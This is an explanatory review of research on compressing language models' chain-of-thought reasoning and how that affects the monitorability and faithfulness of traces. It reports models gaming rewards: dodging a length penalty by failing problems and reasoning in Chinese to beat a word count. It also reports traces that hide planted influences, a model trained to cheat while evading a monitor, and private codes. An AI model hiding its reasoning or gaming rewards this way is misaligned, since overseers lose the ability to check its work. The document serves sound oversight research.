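The exact wording of the request may not matter much. Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, tried 31 prompts, including ones that asked for bullet points, Chinese or no spaces. On a set of maths questions, GPT-4o got 81% right with 586 tokens when told to think step by step, 80% with 415 tokens when told to be concise, and 79% with 189 tokens when told not to use proper grammar. Accuracy fell to 42% when it gave only the answer. Most prompts fell near a single curve relating length to accuracy, regardless of writing style.

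### The shortest trace that still works

Lee and colleagues explain the curve by proposing that each question has a "token complexity", a minimum length τ for a given model:

the answer is correct if length ≥ τ, and incorrect if length < τ

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on one problem, the threshold τ was about 53 tokens, and 29 of the 31 prompts fitted the rule. Across models and benchmarks, the best threshold for each question correctly sorted between 90% and 97% of the results. These figures overstate the support for the rule, because the researchers chose each threshold after seeing the results, and any question that a model always or never gets right fits perfectly.

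If the thresholds are real, however, most traces are far longer than they need to be. Lee and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o could reach its best accuracy on MATH-500 with an average of 172 tokens if it used only as many as each problem needed. It used 635 when thinking step by step and 505 when told to be concise.

The minimum number of reasoning tokens depends on the model as well as the problem. *Mitigating Strategy-Selection Bias in Reasoning for More Effective Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes a marble problem whose minimal solution takes 35 tokens, though a model used 148. But a model may be unable to find the short solution without writing some of the additional text. A stronger model may need less text because it does more in each pass. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, GPT-5 was the most accurate at every level of difficulty and used the fewest tokens, while Kimi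 K2 used the most.

For some tasks, the minimum number of tokens also grows with the size of the input. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) compares tasks that a transformer can solve in parallel, such as finding the largest number in a list, with tasks that it must break into steps, such as working out whether a path connects two points in a network. As the lists got longer, GPT-5.2's token use levelled off and its accuracy stayed near perfect, but its token use kept growing on the second kind of task. Unless the model learns a better method, a length reward that removes this growth will make it fail on large inputs.

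### Why one penalty does not suit every problem

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and the developer subtracts 0.0001 for every token. A correct answer then earns 0.9 if it takes 1,000 tokens but −0.2 if it takes 12,000, which is less than the model would get for giving up immediately. Writing another 5,000 tokens increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points. The developer could make the penalty ten times smaller, but then cutting 1,000 needless tokens from an easy problem would raise the reward by only 0.01.

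The group penalty adjusts to the lengths of each problem's answers, but it always maps them onto the same range of values. If a model's correct answers to a hard problem take between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens, the longest gets −0.5, just as the longest correct answer to an easy problem would.

*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that answer length matters mainly on questions that a model gets right only some of the time. On those questions, accuracy peaked near the average length of the correct answers and fell when answers were shorter or longer. Directly rewarding short outputs sometimes made them longer, and directly rewarding long ones eventually made the model repeat itself in cycles.

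Later methods therefore try to save tokens only where cutting them does little harm. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) uses a strong length penalty on easy problems and a weak one on hard problems, and gives every incorrect answer zero, whatever its length. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (Li, Duo and colleagues, 2026) is stricter, applying a length penalty only if the model has just solved a problem in all eight of its attempts. Answers up to the median length lose nothing, the longest loses a full point, and those in between lose an amount proportional to how far they exceed the median. For four correct answers with the lengths used earlier, the median would be 1,000 tokens and the penalties 0, 0, −0.2 and −1.

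On AIME, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way wrote 18.8% fewer tokens and lost 0.3 points of accuracy. Further training increased the reduction to 28.4% and then 37.5%, with accuracy losses of 1.5 and 2.7 points. Penalties that treated every problem alike shortened traces much more slowly. A hard cutoff on the solved problems made training unstable, and the model began to repeat meaningless text. Hou and colleagues also used a cutoff but did not have this problem, so the failure may be specific to this setup.

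Li and colleagues recommend another round of ordinary training after the penalty to recover the lost accuracy, but this also brings back much of the length. One larger model's traces were 21% shorter after the penalty and only 10% shorter after the recovery. After a second cycle, its accuracy was more than a point above where it had started, but its traces were just 3% shorter. The traces might have grown without the penalty, so 3% could understate the benefit, but the largest savings and the best accuracy still came from different stages of training.

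In every experiment where Li and colleagues prolonged this training, the model eventually started giving wrong answers without any reasoning. They think it had learned to avoid the length penalty by failing problems, since the penalty applies only to problems it has mastered. To prevent this, they stop training when accuracy starts to decline steadily.

### Savings outside mathematics

Most of these methods train on mathematics because a program can check the answers, but the shorter style often carries over to other subjects. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on competition problems and then gave it tasks such as predicting diabetes from a patient's record. Its traces on those tasks were 42% shorter after training with ThinkPrune and 65% shorter after training with the group penalty.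 In most of their experiments, though, the trained models became less consistent when asked the same question repeatedly.

Li and colleagues measured accuracy too, using a version of their 7-billion-parameter model that had lost about three points on AIME:

| Benchmark | Subject | Change in length | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | −41.6% | −0.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | −34.8% | −0.4 |
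| MMLU-Redux | General knowledge | −33.4% | +1.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | −31.8% | +3.7 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | −22.8% | +0.9 |
| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles | −22.1% | −1.3 |

About 18% of the programming outputs that had previously hit the length limit now fit within it and could earn full credit, so the gain in programming doesn't mean the model became better at programming. Logic puzzles had the smallest reduction in tokens and the largest drop in score, perhaps because their reasoning has less to cut.

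L1 controlled the length of its reasoning less precisely outside mathematics, where it missed the requested length by 20% to 40%, compared with 3% on mathematics. Larger token budgets also improved its accuracy less reliably on general knowledge questions.

The largest savings in absolute terms come from agents. Li and colleagues used their penalty to train a coding agent with 309 billion parameters on coding tasks. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, the training cut the agent's use from 105,000 tokens per task to 34,200 and from 96 rounds of tool use to 46. Its success rate fell from 72.1% to 70.3%. At an assumed price of $10 per million output tokens, a hundred tasks would cost about $71 less, plus any savings from rereading its history fewer times. But the agent would also leave about two more problems unsolved, and paying an engineer to fix those by hand could easily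 cost more than $71.

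## What shortening a trace does to the evidence in it

Token counts and accuracy scores don't measure whether a shortened trace still contains what an overseer needs. Suppose an exam question includes a note that most of the reader's colleagues believe the answer is A, and a model writes in its trace that it will trust them and choose A. Leaving out that admission would save tokens without changing the answer, so a length penalty rewards the omission just as it rewards skipping a redundant check. *Monitoring Monitorability* lists length penalties among the developments that could make traces harder to monitor.

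Much of what these penalties remove looks like padding. *ExpThink* (2026) describes a training method that cut the average number of reasoning steps on mathematics problems from 218 to 81. Words such as "but", "wait" and "alternatively" became 79% less frequent, and accuracy rose from 50.3% to 52.3%. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for short correct answers. The model then used about half as many tokens on grade-school problems, with similar accuracy, but only 16% fewer on the harder AIME problems, as one would expect if easy problems contain the most padding.

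Words that don't help the model reach its answer, such as a "wait" that marks a change of mind, can still help a reader. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) suggests that a trace may also let the model consider whether its answer could cause harm, and that aggressive shortening may prevent this. This conjecture still needs testing.

### Conflicting results on length penalties

Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict* that length penalties would reduce monitorability, and confirmed this in toy tasks by penalizing traces above a fixed length.

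*Reasoning Under Pressure* (MacDermott, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that length penalties had no consistent effect on how easy a model is to monitor after controlling for accuracy. The control matters because a penalty can also make a model less accurate, which might itself change how easy the model is to monitor. The penalty counted words, and models learned to exploit it by reasoning in Chinese, presumably because Chinese has no spaces between words. A developer who wants to save money therefore needs to penalize tokens, and a monitor may need to read more than one language.

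Each of these studies used one kind of penalty. Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared three: the hard cutoff from ThinkPrune, the target length from L1 and the Kimi Team's group penalty. They trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Think on competition mathematics with each method. They tested the L1 models at requested lengths of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which gives five settings per model and 15 in all.

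### How well a trace predicts other answers

Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured faithfulness by asking whether a trace helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. They used seven tasks. In one, the model decides from a short description whether a patient has diabetes. The test works as follows:

1. The model writes a trace and an answer for one patient.
2. A second model, the predictor, sees the description and the answer but not the trace. It predicts the first model's answer for a similar patient.
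3. The predictor tries again with the trace.

The score, called normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is

NSG = (accuracy with the trace − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

For the original Olmo3-7B, the predictors were right 64.18% of the time without the trace and 77.92% with it. The gain is 13.74 points out of a possible 35.82, so the traces reduced the predictors' mistakes by 38.4%, which is the NSG. After L1 training, at a requested length of 512 tokens, the traces raised accuracy only from 65.22% to 72.72%, for an NSG of 21.5%.

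The table shows the NSG for every setting, with the model's consistency in brackets. Consistency is how often the model's answer matches its most common answer when it is asked the same question ten times.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% (89.1%) | 29.8% (90.9%) | 38.4% (91.9%) |
| Hard cutoff | 29.0% (87.9%) | 29.6% (91.3%) | 38.5% (91.5%) |
| Group penalty | 23.0% (84.9%) | 33.1% (90.9%) | 29.7% (88.8%) |
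| L1, 512 tokens | 24.6% (88.0%) | 30.6% (89.4%) | 21.5% (84.7%) |
| L1, 1,000 tokens | 24.3% (87.1%) | 26.4% (89.3%) | 21.3% (84.4%) |
| L1, 3,000 tokens | 26.4% (86.2%) | 25.3% (87.8%) | 20.3% (83.2%) |

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings, but trace length explains little of the drop. The group penalty shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 65% and raised its NSG. When L1 requested 3,000 tokens from Olmo3-7B, the traces were nearly three times as long as Qwen3-8B's shortened ones, yet Olmo3-7B's NSG fell by 18 points.

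Changes in consistency explain much more of the loss in faithfulness than changes in length do. If a model answers "yes" to a question 60% of the time, nobody can predict its answer correctly more than 60% of the time, however good the trace is. Across the 15 settings, the change in NSG had a correlation of 0.87 with the change in consistency and 0.46 with the change in length. Lewis-Lim and colleagues estimate that the lower limit on predictability accounts for more than half of the loss in 8 of the 11 settings where faithfulness fell.

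For example, when predicting diabetes, the original Olmo3-7B answered "yes" for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and "no" for 99% of the others, and its traces gave glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training, with a requested length of 1,000 tokens, it answered "yes" in 91% of samples for patients with diabetic levels, about half for prediabetic patients and a quarter for patients with normal levels. The traces still gave glucose as the main factor, but the answers no longer reliably followed glucose levels. NSG on this task dropped from 76.7% to 11.8%.

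Some of this damage may come from L1 training rather than from shortening the traces. At the two shorter requested lengths, all three models lost 14 to 24 percentage points of accuracy on MATH-500. Olmo3-7B also barely responded to the requested length, averaging 1,231 tokens when asked for 512 and 1,422 when asked for 3,000. By comparison, the group penalty cut Qwen3-8B's traces on the same problems from 4,406 tokens to 855 and lowered its accuracy by one point.

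The traces themselves did lose some information, mostly about cases where a small change in the question changes the answer. Even the original traces misled the predictors in these cases, lowering their accuracy by two or three points. In one example, the original Olmo3-7B's trace mentioned a patient's low genetic risk but dismissed it and treated glucose as the deciding factor. The model then gave the opposite answer for a patient who differed only in having medium genetic risk. All three predictors got this right without the trace and wrong with it. After training, accuracy on such cases fell by another three to eight points in 10 of the 15 settings.

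### Whether the trace admits an influence

To test monitorability, Lewis-Lim and colleagues gave a monitor only the trace and asked it whether something planted in the prompt had influenced the answer. In one test, the model helps a user with a decision after learning the user's views from either a short profile or material such as emails. The other adds a sentence to a medical exam question, claiming that most colleagues favour a particular wrong option or that doctors choose it most often.

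Flattery remained easy to detect. No model's g-mean squared fell by more than 0.08 after training, although some traces became 70% shorter. Even the shortest traces usually summarized the user's profile first and then related the answer to it.

On the medical questions, most settings lost 0.1 or less. The exception was L1 at 512 tokens, where all three models lost more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62. The evidence disappeared in different ways:

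- **The cue went unmentioned.** When Qwen3-8B gave the suggested wrong answer, the monitor judged that the trace had ignored the cue in 40% of cases, up from 6% for the original model. The trace made a clinical argument for the same answer instead.
- **The cue became supporting evidence.** Qwen3-4B often still mentioned its colleagues' opinion, but as confirmation of a conclusion that it appeared to have reached on clinical grounds. The share of such cases rose from 11% to 37%.

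Monitorability depended more on how much training had shortened the traces relative to the original model's than on their absolute length. Olmo3-7B's traces under L1 at 512 tokens were longer than Qwen3-8B's under the hard cutoff, yet they scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B's scored 0.83. This makes the loss of monitorability hard for customers to spot, because they rarely have access to a commercial model from before its length training.

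Few companies would deploy the L1 models at 512 tokens, the setting with the largest losses, because their scores on MATH-500 fell by 20 to 24 points. The group penalty cut most of the tokens on mathematics with little loss of accuracy or monitorability, so commercial and oversight interests mostly aligned in these tests.

However, a monitorability score can stay stable while the model's behaviour changes. The claim about what doctors most often choose raised Olmo3-7B's probability of giving the wrong answer by 25 percentage points before training with the group penalty and by 39 points after. A monitor might catch the same fraction of these errors and still miss more of them in total.

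None of the tests involved agents. Lewis-Lim and colleagues considered a benchmark in which agents pursue hidden objectives during long tasks, but even models with 32 billion parameters could not complete the tasks reliably enough to be evaluated.

### When a shorter limit helps

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, studied ordinary reinforcement learning with no length penalty. The title refers to earlier findings that monitorability often rises early in such training although nothing rewards it. They varied the maximum length of a response during training and measured monitorability by g-mean squared, mostly with planted hints. A cap acts much like ThinkPrune's cutoff, since a response that runs into it can't finish its answer. They trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics at three caps, then tested it on four kinds of question:

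| Cap in training | Mathematics | Code | Science | General | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 6,144 tokens | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 8,192 tokens | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The models with looser length limits performed slightly better but were harder to monitor. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a tight limit favours concise, informative reasoning, while a loose one permits diffuse or redundant text. The evidence is weak, though, since it comes from one small model trained on one subject, and all of these scores are low.

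The training data mattered at least as much as the cap. Xiong and colleagues started with models trained on mathematics, code and science, then trained them further to follow precise instructions. The best average score rose from 0.54 to 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.42 to 0.57 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. A developer might be able to offset some of the harm from a length penalty by changing what else the model learns.

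Their analysis of the models' attention also casts some doubt on tests with planted hints. As monitorability rose, the traces and answers drew more on the prompt, while the answers drew less on the traces. A model could therefore score well by repeating the prompt's contents, including the hint, even if its answer depends little on the trace. Xiong and colleagues call this a possible "false sense of monitorability".

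### What could reconcile the results

The amount of compression probably explains part of the disagreement. In Lewis-Lim and colleagues' medical test, moderate compression did little harm and heavy compression did a lot. Tightening the limit on a very wordy model may help at first by removing padding, then do harm once it starts to remove substance. That would fit both the losses under heavy compression and Xiong and colleagues' gains from a tighter cap, but no published study seems to have tested a single model across the full range of compression.

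The effect of shortening a trace also depends on the task. Admitting that a user's politics influenced an answer takes one sentence, which fits within almost any length limit. When a colleague's opinion influences a diagnosis, the trace has to fit that admission alongside clinical arguments that could justify the same answer. OpenAI found that longer traces are easier to monitor, but it did so by changing the reasoning effort of a fixed model, which doesn't teach the model what to leave out.

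Scores may also differ with the metric and the monitor's instructions. Lewis-Lim and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues both use g-mean squared, which also accounts for false alarms. If detections and false alarms both fell, a study that reported only detection rates could find a loss where they would find none. In the medical test, Lewis-Lim and colleagues' monitor did not count a cue that the model used only to check an answer it had already reached. A monitor that accepted any mention of the cue would have passed many of Qwen3-4B's shortened traces.

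Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared their trained models with the originals. Xiong and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning on mathematics can change monitorability by itself, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of length pressure from that of further training.

A better experiment would train several copies of one model on the same problems for the same number of steps, with pressure to shorten their traces ranging from none to severe. The same monitors would read traces from every copy, on tasks where the evidence fits in a sentence and on tasks where it takes a long argument. Researchers would report detection and false alarms separately and compare copies with similar accuracy.

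The experiment would also need a control for length. Researchers could delete random sentences from the longer traces until they match the length of the shortened ones. If a monitor does equally badly on both sets, the loss comes from having less text. If it does worse on the traces from the trained model, training has disproportionately removed the sentences the monitor needs. If it does better on them, training has mostly removed padding.

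### Rewarding traces for being informative

A developer might try to restore the missing evidence through further training, by rewarding the model when a monitor judges its trace correctly. *Reasoning Under Pressure* found only limited and inconsistent gains from this method, which also requires the developer to know in advance what the monitor should look for.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, propose a more general target, the mutual information between the trace and the output. This is the amount by which seeing the trace reduces uncertainty about the output, beyond what the prompt already reveals. They prove that a trace can't help a monitor predict a property of the output unless this quantity is above zero. But a positive value is not enough, because

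information about the output = information about the monitored property + information about everything else in the output

A trace that covers only a program's variable names gives information about the program, but not about whether the program cheats. A monitor can also fail to interpret a trace that contains the relevant information.

Their later paper, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), turns this quantity into a separate stage of training. The model writes several traces and outputs for each prompt. Each trace then earns

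reward = (1 / output length) × [log P(output given its own trace) − log (average P(output) over all the traces in the group)]

Suppose a model writes four traces about a loan application and the output is the single token "approve". That token has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after each of the other three, so the average is 0.35. The reward is log(0.8 / 0.35), or about 0.83. If the token had a probability of 0.8 after all four traces, the reward would be log(1), or zero. A trace full of remarks that could precede any decision therefore gets no reward.

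A model could increase this reward by inventing a private code, in which harmless phrases stand for particular outputs. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues penalize the model if its outputs after a given trace differ too much from the original model's. They also cap the reward for the most informative traces in each group, so that training concentrates on the others. Because the reward involves no monitor, the model isn't learning to satisfy or evade a particular one. But the reward still influences the content of traces, and Baker and colleagues had concluded that developers may have to avoid training that content directly.

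### How much the repair recovers

Anwar and colleagues first shortened the traces of gpt-oss-120b with the penalty from Li, Duo and colleagues, which applies only to problems the model has mastered. They trained it on science questions for 200 steps. Another model graded the traces from zero to four for legibility and coverage, and the monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two grades. On GPQA Diamond, it fell from 3.794 to 3.480. The table shows the effect of the repair with the looser of two limits on how far outputs could drift:

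| Benchmark | Lost monitorability recovered | Token savings kept | Accuracy: original → shortened → repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 56.3% | 80.2% | 50.4% → 44.3% → 46.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 42.4% | 82.2% | 78.6% → 75.5% → 76.7% |
| AIME | 23.6% | 72.5% | 77.9% → 58.8% → 64.2% |

On GPQA Diamond, the repair gives up a fifth of the savings from compression and recovers more than half of the lost monitorability. The tradeoff is worse on AIME, where the share of monitorability recovered is smaller than the share of savings given up. Compression also lowered accuracy on AIME by 19 points, and the repair restored fewer than six of them.

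The percentages are hard to check against the paper's other figures. The shortened model averages 3.480 on GPQA Diamond, slightly higher than the repaired model's 3.465, which would mean the repair recovered nothing. The two scores may come from different rounds of grading.

Stopping the compression earlier might have worked almost as well as repairing the model afterward. After 100 steps, the score on GPQA Diamond was 3.617, a loss 44% smaller than after 200 steps. In a related test on GPQA questions, the median trace had already fallen from 681 tokens to 315, compared with 230 after 200 steps. Stopping at 100 steps would have kept about 81% of the savings without a repair stage. The repair reversed 56% of the loss, only slightly more than the 44% that stopping early would have avoided.

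Anwar and colleagues tested whether a monitor would catch misbehaviour, which grades for legibility and coverage don't measure. They used other models, including a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained to cheat on coding tasks while evading a monitor. The repair reduced this model's cheating from 86.3% of attempts to 26.6% and raised the share of cheating that the monitor caught from 1.4% to 37.4%. False alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Most of the reduction in cheating came from new traces that led to honest code. Without the limit on drift, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheating but also flagged 20.1% of the innocent attempts, and the model solved fewer than half as many tasks properly.

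Compression also made gpt-oss-120b more likely to follow rules about how it wrote its traces, a skill that could help a model hide something, and the repair did not undo this. When Anwar and colleagues gave the original model such rules, it complied 3.2% of the time. After 200 steps of compression, the rate was 6.1% when adjusted for length, and after the repair it was 7.0%. These rates are all low, but shorter traces may be somewhat easier for a model to control.

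The same training may make an ordinary model's traces more informative, but it also makes them longer. When Anwar and colleagues applied it to gpt-oss-120b without compressing it first, the share of traces on GPQA Diamond with at least one passage that measurably affected the answer rose from 41.9% to 45.5%, a difference within the margin of error. The average trace grew from 71 sentences to 115.

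## Distilling reasoning into smaller models and shorter outputs

Instead of rewarding a model for writing less, a developer can show it examples of cheaper output and train it to imitate them. This is called distillation. The examples come from a teacher, which may be a larger model or the same model with more time to reason, and the model that learns from them is the student. Three different procedures share the name:

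| Procedure | Training example | What it saves | What an overseer can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace distillation | Question, teacher's trace, answer | Cost per token, because the student is smaller | A full trace by the student |
| Compressed-trace distillation | Question, shortened trace, answer | Some of the tokens | An abridged trace |
| Direct-answer distillation | Question, answer | Nearly all the reasoning tokens | The answer |

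The basic training objective is similar in all three. *HEAL* (2026) gives it as the sum of two losses:

loss = −Σ log P(trace token | question, earlier tokens) − Σ log P(answer token | question, trace, earlier tokens)

P is the probability the student assigns to each token in the example. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11. Compressed-trace distillation uses a shorter trace in the first sum. Direct-answer distillation drops that sum and removes the trace from the second, so the objective does not depend on how the teacher reached its answer.

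### Copying a larger model's traces

To build a training set for trace distillation, a developer runs the teacher on many questions and keeps the traces that end in the right answer. Students usually learn from the text alone, because companies often don't release their models' token probabilities and different model families divide text into different tokens (*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, 2026). Anyone who can obtain a teacher's traces can therefore copy some of its skill, which gives providers a reason to hide the traces.

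*Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023), an early example, used a large model's explanations to train small T5 models. One T5 model outperformed a model 45 times its size on ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another. The T5 models learned to explain and to answer as separate tasks, so they could answer without writing an explanation first. The DeepSeek-R1 distilled models of 2025 do write a reasoning trace before answering. DeepSeek trained them on 800,000 examples, according to *NaturalThoughts* (Li, Emad and colleagues, 2025).

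Li and colleagues at Meta also used R1 as a teacher and studied which of its traces were most useful. Their students kept improving as the number of examples grew, even when the examples were chosen at random, but they learned the most per example from difficult questions with long traces. The full responses in the training set averaged about 3,500 words. A student trained on such responses also learns to write long ones, so the savings come from a lower cost per token rather than from shorter outputs.

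To shorten the output, some students were trained on full traces for hard questions and only R1's final responses for the rest. This gave a better balance of accuracy and length, but an overseer would get a full trace only when the student treated a question as hard.

A correct trace can also be poor training data for a particular student. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) measures this by showing the student part of a teacher's trace and counting how often it finishes the problem correctly. A student might learn to write a step that it can't use. This matters for oversight because OpenAI's small models, whose long traces were easier to monitor, had developed their reasoning through reinforcement learning, and copied traces may not be as informative.

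### Choosing what to leave out

Compressed-trace distillation requires a way to choose which text to drop. One simple measure of a token's importance is how hard it is to predict from the tokens before it. But tokens near the end of a sentence are usually easier to predict, so this measure undervalues them even when they contain the result.

*TokenSkip* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead used a scoring model called LLMLingua-2. LLMLingua-2's developers had GPT-4 label words as important or unimportant, then trained a small model to predict the labels from the text on both sides of each word. To shorten a trace to 60% of its length, TokenSkip keeps the 60% of tokens with the highest scores. This tends to keep equations and remove words such as "so" and "since". For a problem in which Deanna is 26 and Marcus is five years younger, part of the compressed trace reads "Deanna 26 Marcus five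 younger 26 - 5 21".

Xia and colleagues trained models on their own correct traces, shortened by varying amounts, and put the compression ratio in the prompt so that users could choose it later. Training a 14-billion-parameter model took about 2.5 hours on two consumer graphics cards. That model's traces on grade-school problems shrank from 313 tokens to 181, and its accuracy fell by less than 0.4 points. Llama-3.1-8B did less well when the aim was to halve the trace:

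| Method | Grade-school tokens | Grade-school accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 213 | 86.2% | 503 | 48.6% |
| Request in the prompt | 189 | 83.7% | 471 | 47.8% |
| Hard cutoff, no training | 104 | 7.0% | 284 | 27.4% |
| TokenSkip | 113 | 78.2% | 292 | 40.2% |

Xia and colleagues argue that compressed traces remain interpretable because another model can turn them back into full sentences. Their example raises doubt about this because the restored solution to the age problem includes equations, such as M = D − 5, that weren't in the original trace. The restoring model wrote a plausible derivation from the fragments, and an overseer couldn't tell which parts the first model had used.

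In *C3oT* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 shortened reasoning traces by rewriting them whole instead of deleting words. One trace ends by adding 48 and 24 to find that Natalia sold 72 clips in two months. The short version gives only the total, so a reader can no longer check the addition in that line.

Kang and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model got 37.4% of grade-school problems right after training on long reasoning traces, but 31.0% after training on short ones. When they trained it on both, with a different instruction for each, and then asked for short traces, it scored 36.9%. Its traces were 57% shorter than those of the model trained only on long ones. The long examples seem to have taught it steps that it could later omit from its short traces.

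Fixed examples have another weakness, which *Better Starts, Better Ends* (2026) points out: they may differ from the text that the student writes when it works alone. Several 2026 methods therefore start from the student's own traces. In *Reasoning Compression with Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026), a larger model rewrites them more concisely. In *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a teacher evaluates each token the student writes under two prompts, one that encourages brief reasoning and one that encourages long reasoning. The difference between the two log-probabilities shows which tokens belong to the brief style:

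score = log P(token | low-effort prompt) − log P(token | high-effort prompt)

If "wait" has a probability of 0.02 under the first prompt and 0.10 under the second, its score is log(0.2), or −1.6, and training makes the word less likely. The method substantially shortened traces across nine benchmarks without reducing performance. But neither this score nor TokenSkip's measures whether a token would help a monitor.

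Distillation can cause more damage when the teacher model is given the answer. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines methods in which a copy of the model is given a correct solution and then guides the original. It cites earlier findings that such teachers leave out expressions of doubt and that their students become worse at correcting their own mistakes. In one of the paper's own tests, this training raised Qwen3-8B's chemistry score from 41.3% to 77.7% but lowered its average in four other areas by 16.6 points. Reinforcement learning raised the chemistry score to only 68.9% but slightly improved the others.

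### Training a model to answer directly

The third procedure removes the trace altogether. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, took its name from the psychological distinction between slow, deliberate thinking and fast, automatic thinking. They used Llama-2-70B as both teacher and student:

1. The model answers each question several times, writing intermediate text. The questions need no answer key.
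2. A filter keeps answers that agree across attempts, or that stay the same after an irrelevant change to the question.
3. The researchers discard the intermediate text and train the model on the questions and the remaining answers.

The results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Direct answer | With intermediate text | Direct answer after distillation | Tokens, with text → distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
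| Joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% | 42 → 26 |
| Tracking coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% | 112 → 50 |
| Trivia with a misleading opinion | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% | 147 → 56 |
| Judging two responses (agreement with people) | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% | 2,118 → 4 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% | 270 → 18 |

Some of the improvement came from practice at the task. Training the model on its own filtered direct answers, with no intermediate text at any stage, raised its accuracy on the letter task to 69.5%.

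Mathematics was the clear failure, with a score of 7.1%. A likely reason is that the student had to discover a multistep calculation from final answers alone and fit it into very few forward passes. Errors in the training answers can't explain a score this low, since 56.8% of the answers were correct.

Newer systems mostly answer directly when classifying and ranking. *R3A* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that reasons about whether a document is relevant to a search. A 1.5-billion-parameter student learned from 50,000 examples to reproduce the model's scores without writing a trace. *SAGE* (2026) reports a still smaller student that predicts a single token and handles over 10,000 queries a second. Its agreement with the 8-billion-parameter model it learned from was 0.767, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The model in *LARF* (2026) learns to write reasons during training,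 but the developers remove the part that writes them before using the model to train the search system's student.

Some tasks don't require a reasoning trace. *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) found that models that answered directly averaged 91.5% on film reviews, compared with 86.7% for models that reasoned or had learned from reasoning models. On a harder test with many categories of emotion, reasoning raised the average from 36.6% to 38.6%.

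### Removing the steps gradually

A model can learn to solve harder problems without a reasoning trace if the trace is removed gradually during training. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) call this stepwise internalization in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*. An earlier method, from *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), instead trained a model to predict a teacher's hidden states.

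Take 12 × 34, which is 12 × 4 + 12 × 30, or 48 + 360 = 408. Deng and colleagues wrote numbers backwards, because the last digits are the easiest to work out first, so the trace is "8 4 + 0 6 3" and the answer is "8 0 4". Training removes one token at a time from the left:

| Stage | Trace the model learns to write | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
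| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | none | 8 0 4 |

At stage 1, the model has to write the 4 without having written the 8 before it. By stage 6, it has to do all the intermediate work internally. If the full trace has m tokens and training has removed s of them, the loss is

loss = −log P(trace tokens s + 1 to m, then the answer | question)

For larger numbers, Deng and colleagues removed eight tokens after each pass through the training data. A trace for multiplying two nine-digit numbers has 246 tokens, so removing all of it took about 31 passes. The process was fragile. In their tests on seven-digit numbers, training failed when they removed 16 tokens at a time or removed tokens from the right. Two nine-digit runs differed only in their random starting conditions, and one never learned the task.

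After learning to do the steps internally, GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters and 12 layers, multiplied nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy and ran about 11 times as fast as when it wrote the steps out. With ordinary training on questions and answers, it got every nine-digit problem wrong. It couldn't internalize all the steps for 11-digit numbers, but a version that still wrote out some of them was over 70% accurate and four times as fast as one that wrote them all.

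Word problems were harder to internalize. Mistral 7B solved 68% of grade-school problems with a trace, 51% after stepwise internalization and 38% after training on answers alone. For Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 74%, 31% and 28%, so internalization gained only three points over training on answers alone.

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how a two-layer model multiplies four-digit numbers after stepwise internalization. The model was 100% accurate, while models with ordinary training stayed below 1%. Its first layer computes products of pairs of digits and stores them at earlier positions in the text. The second layer retrieves the products needed for each digit of the answer.

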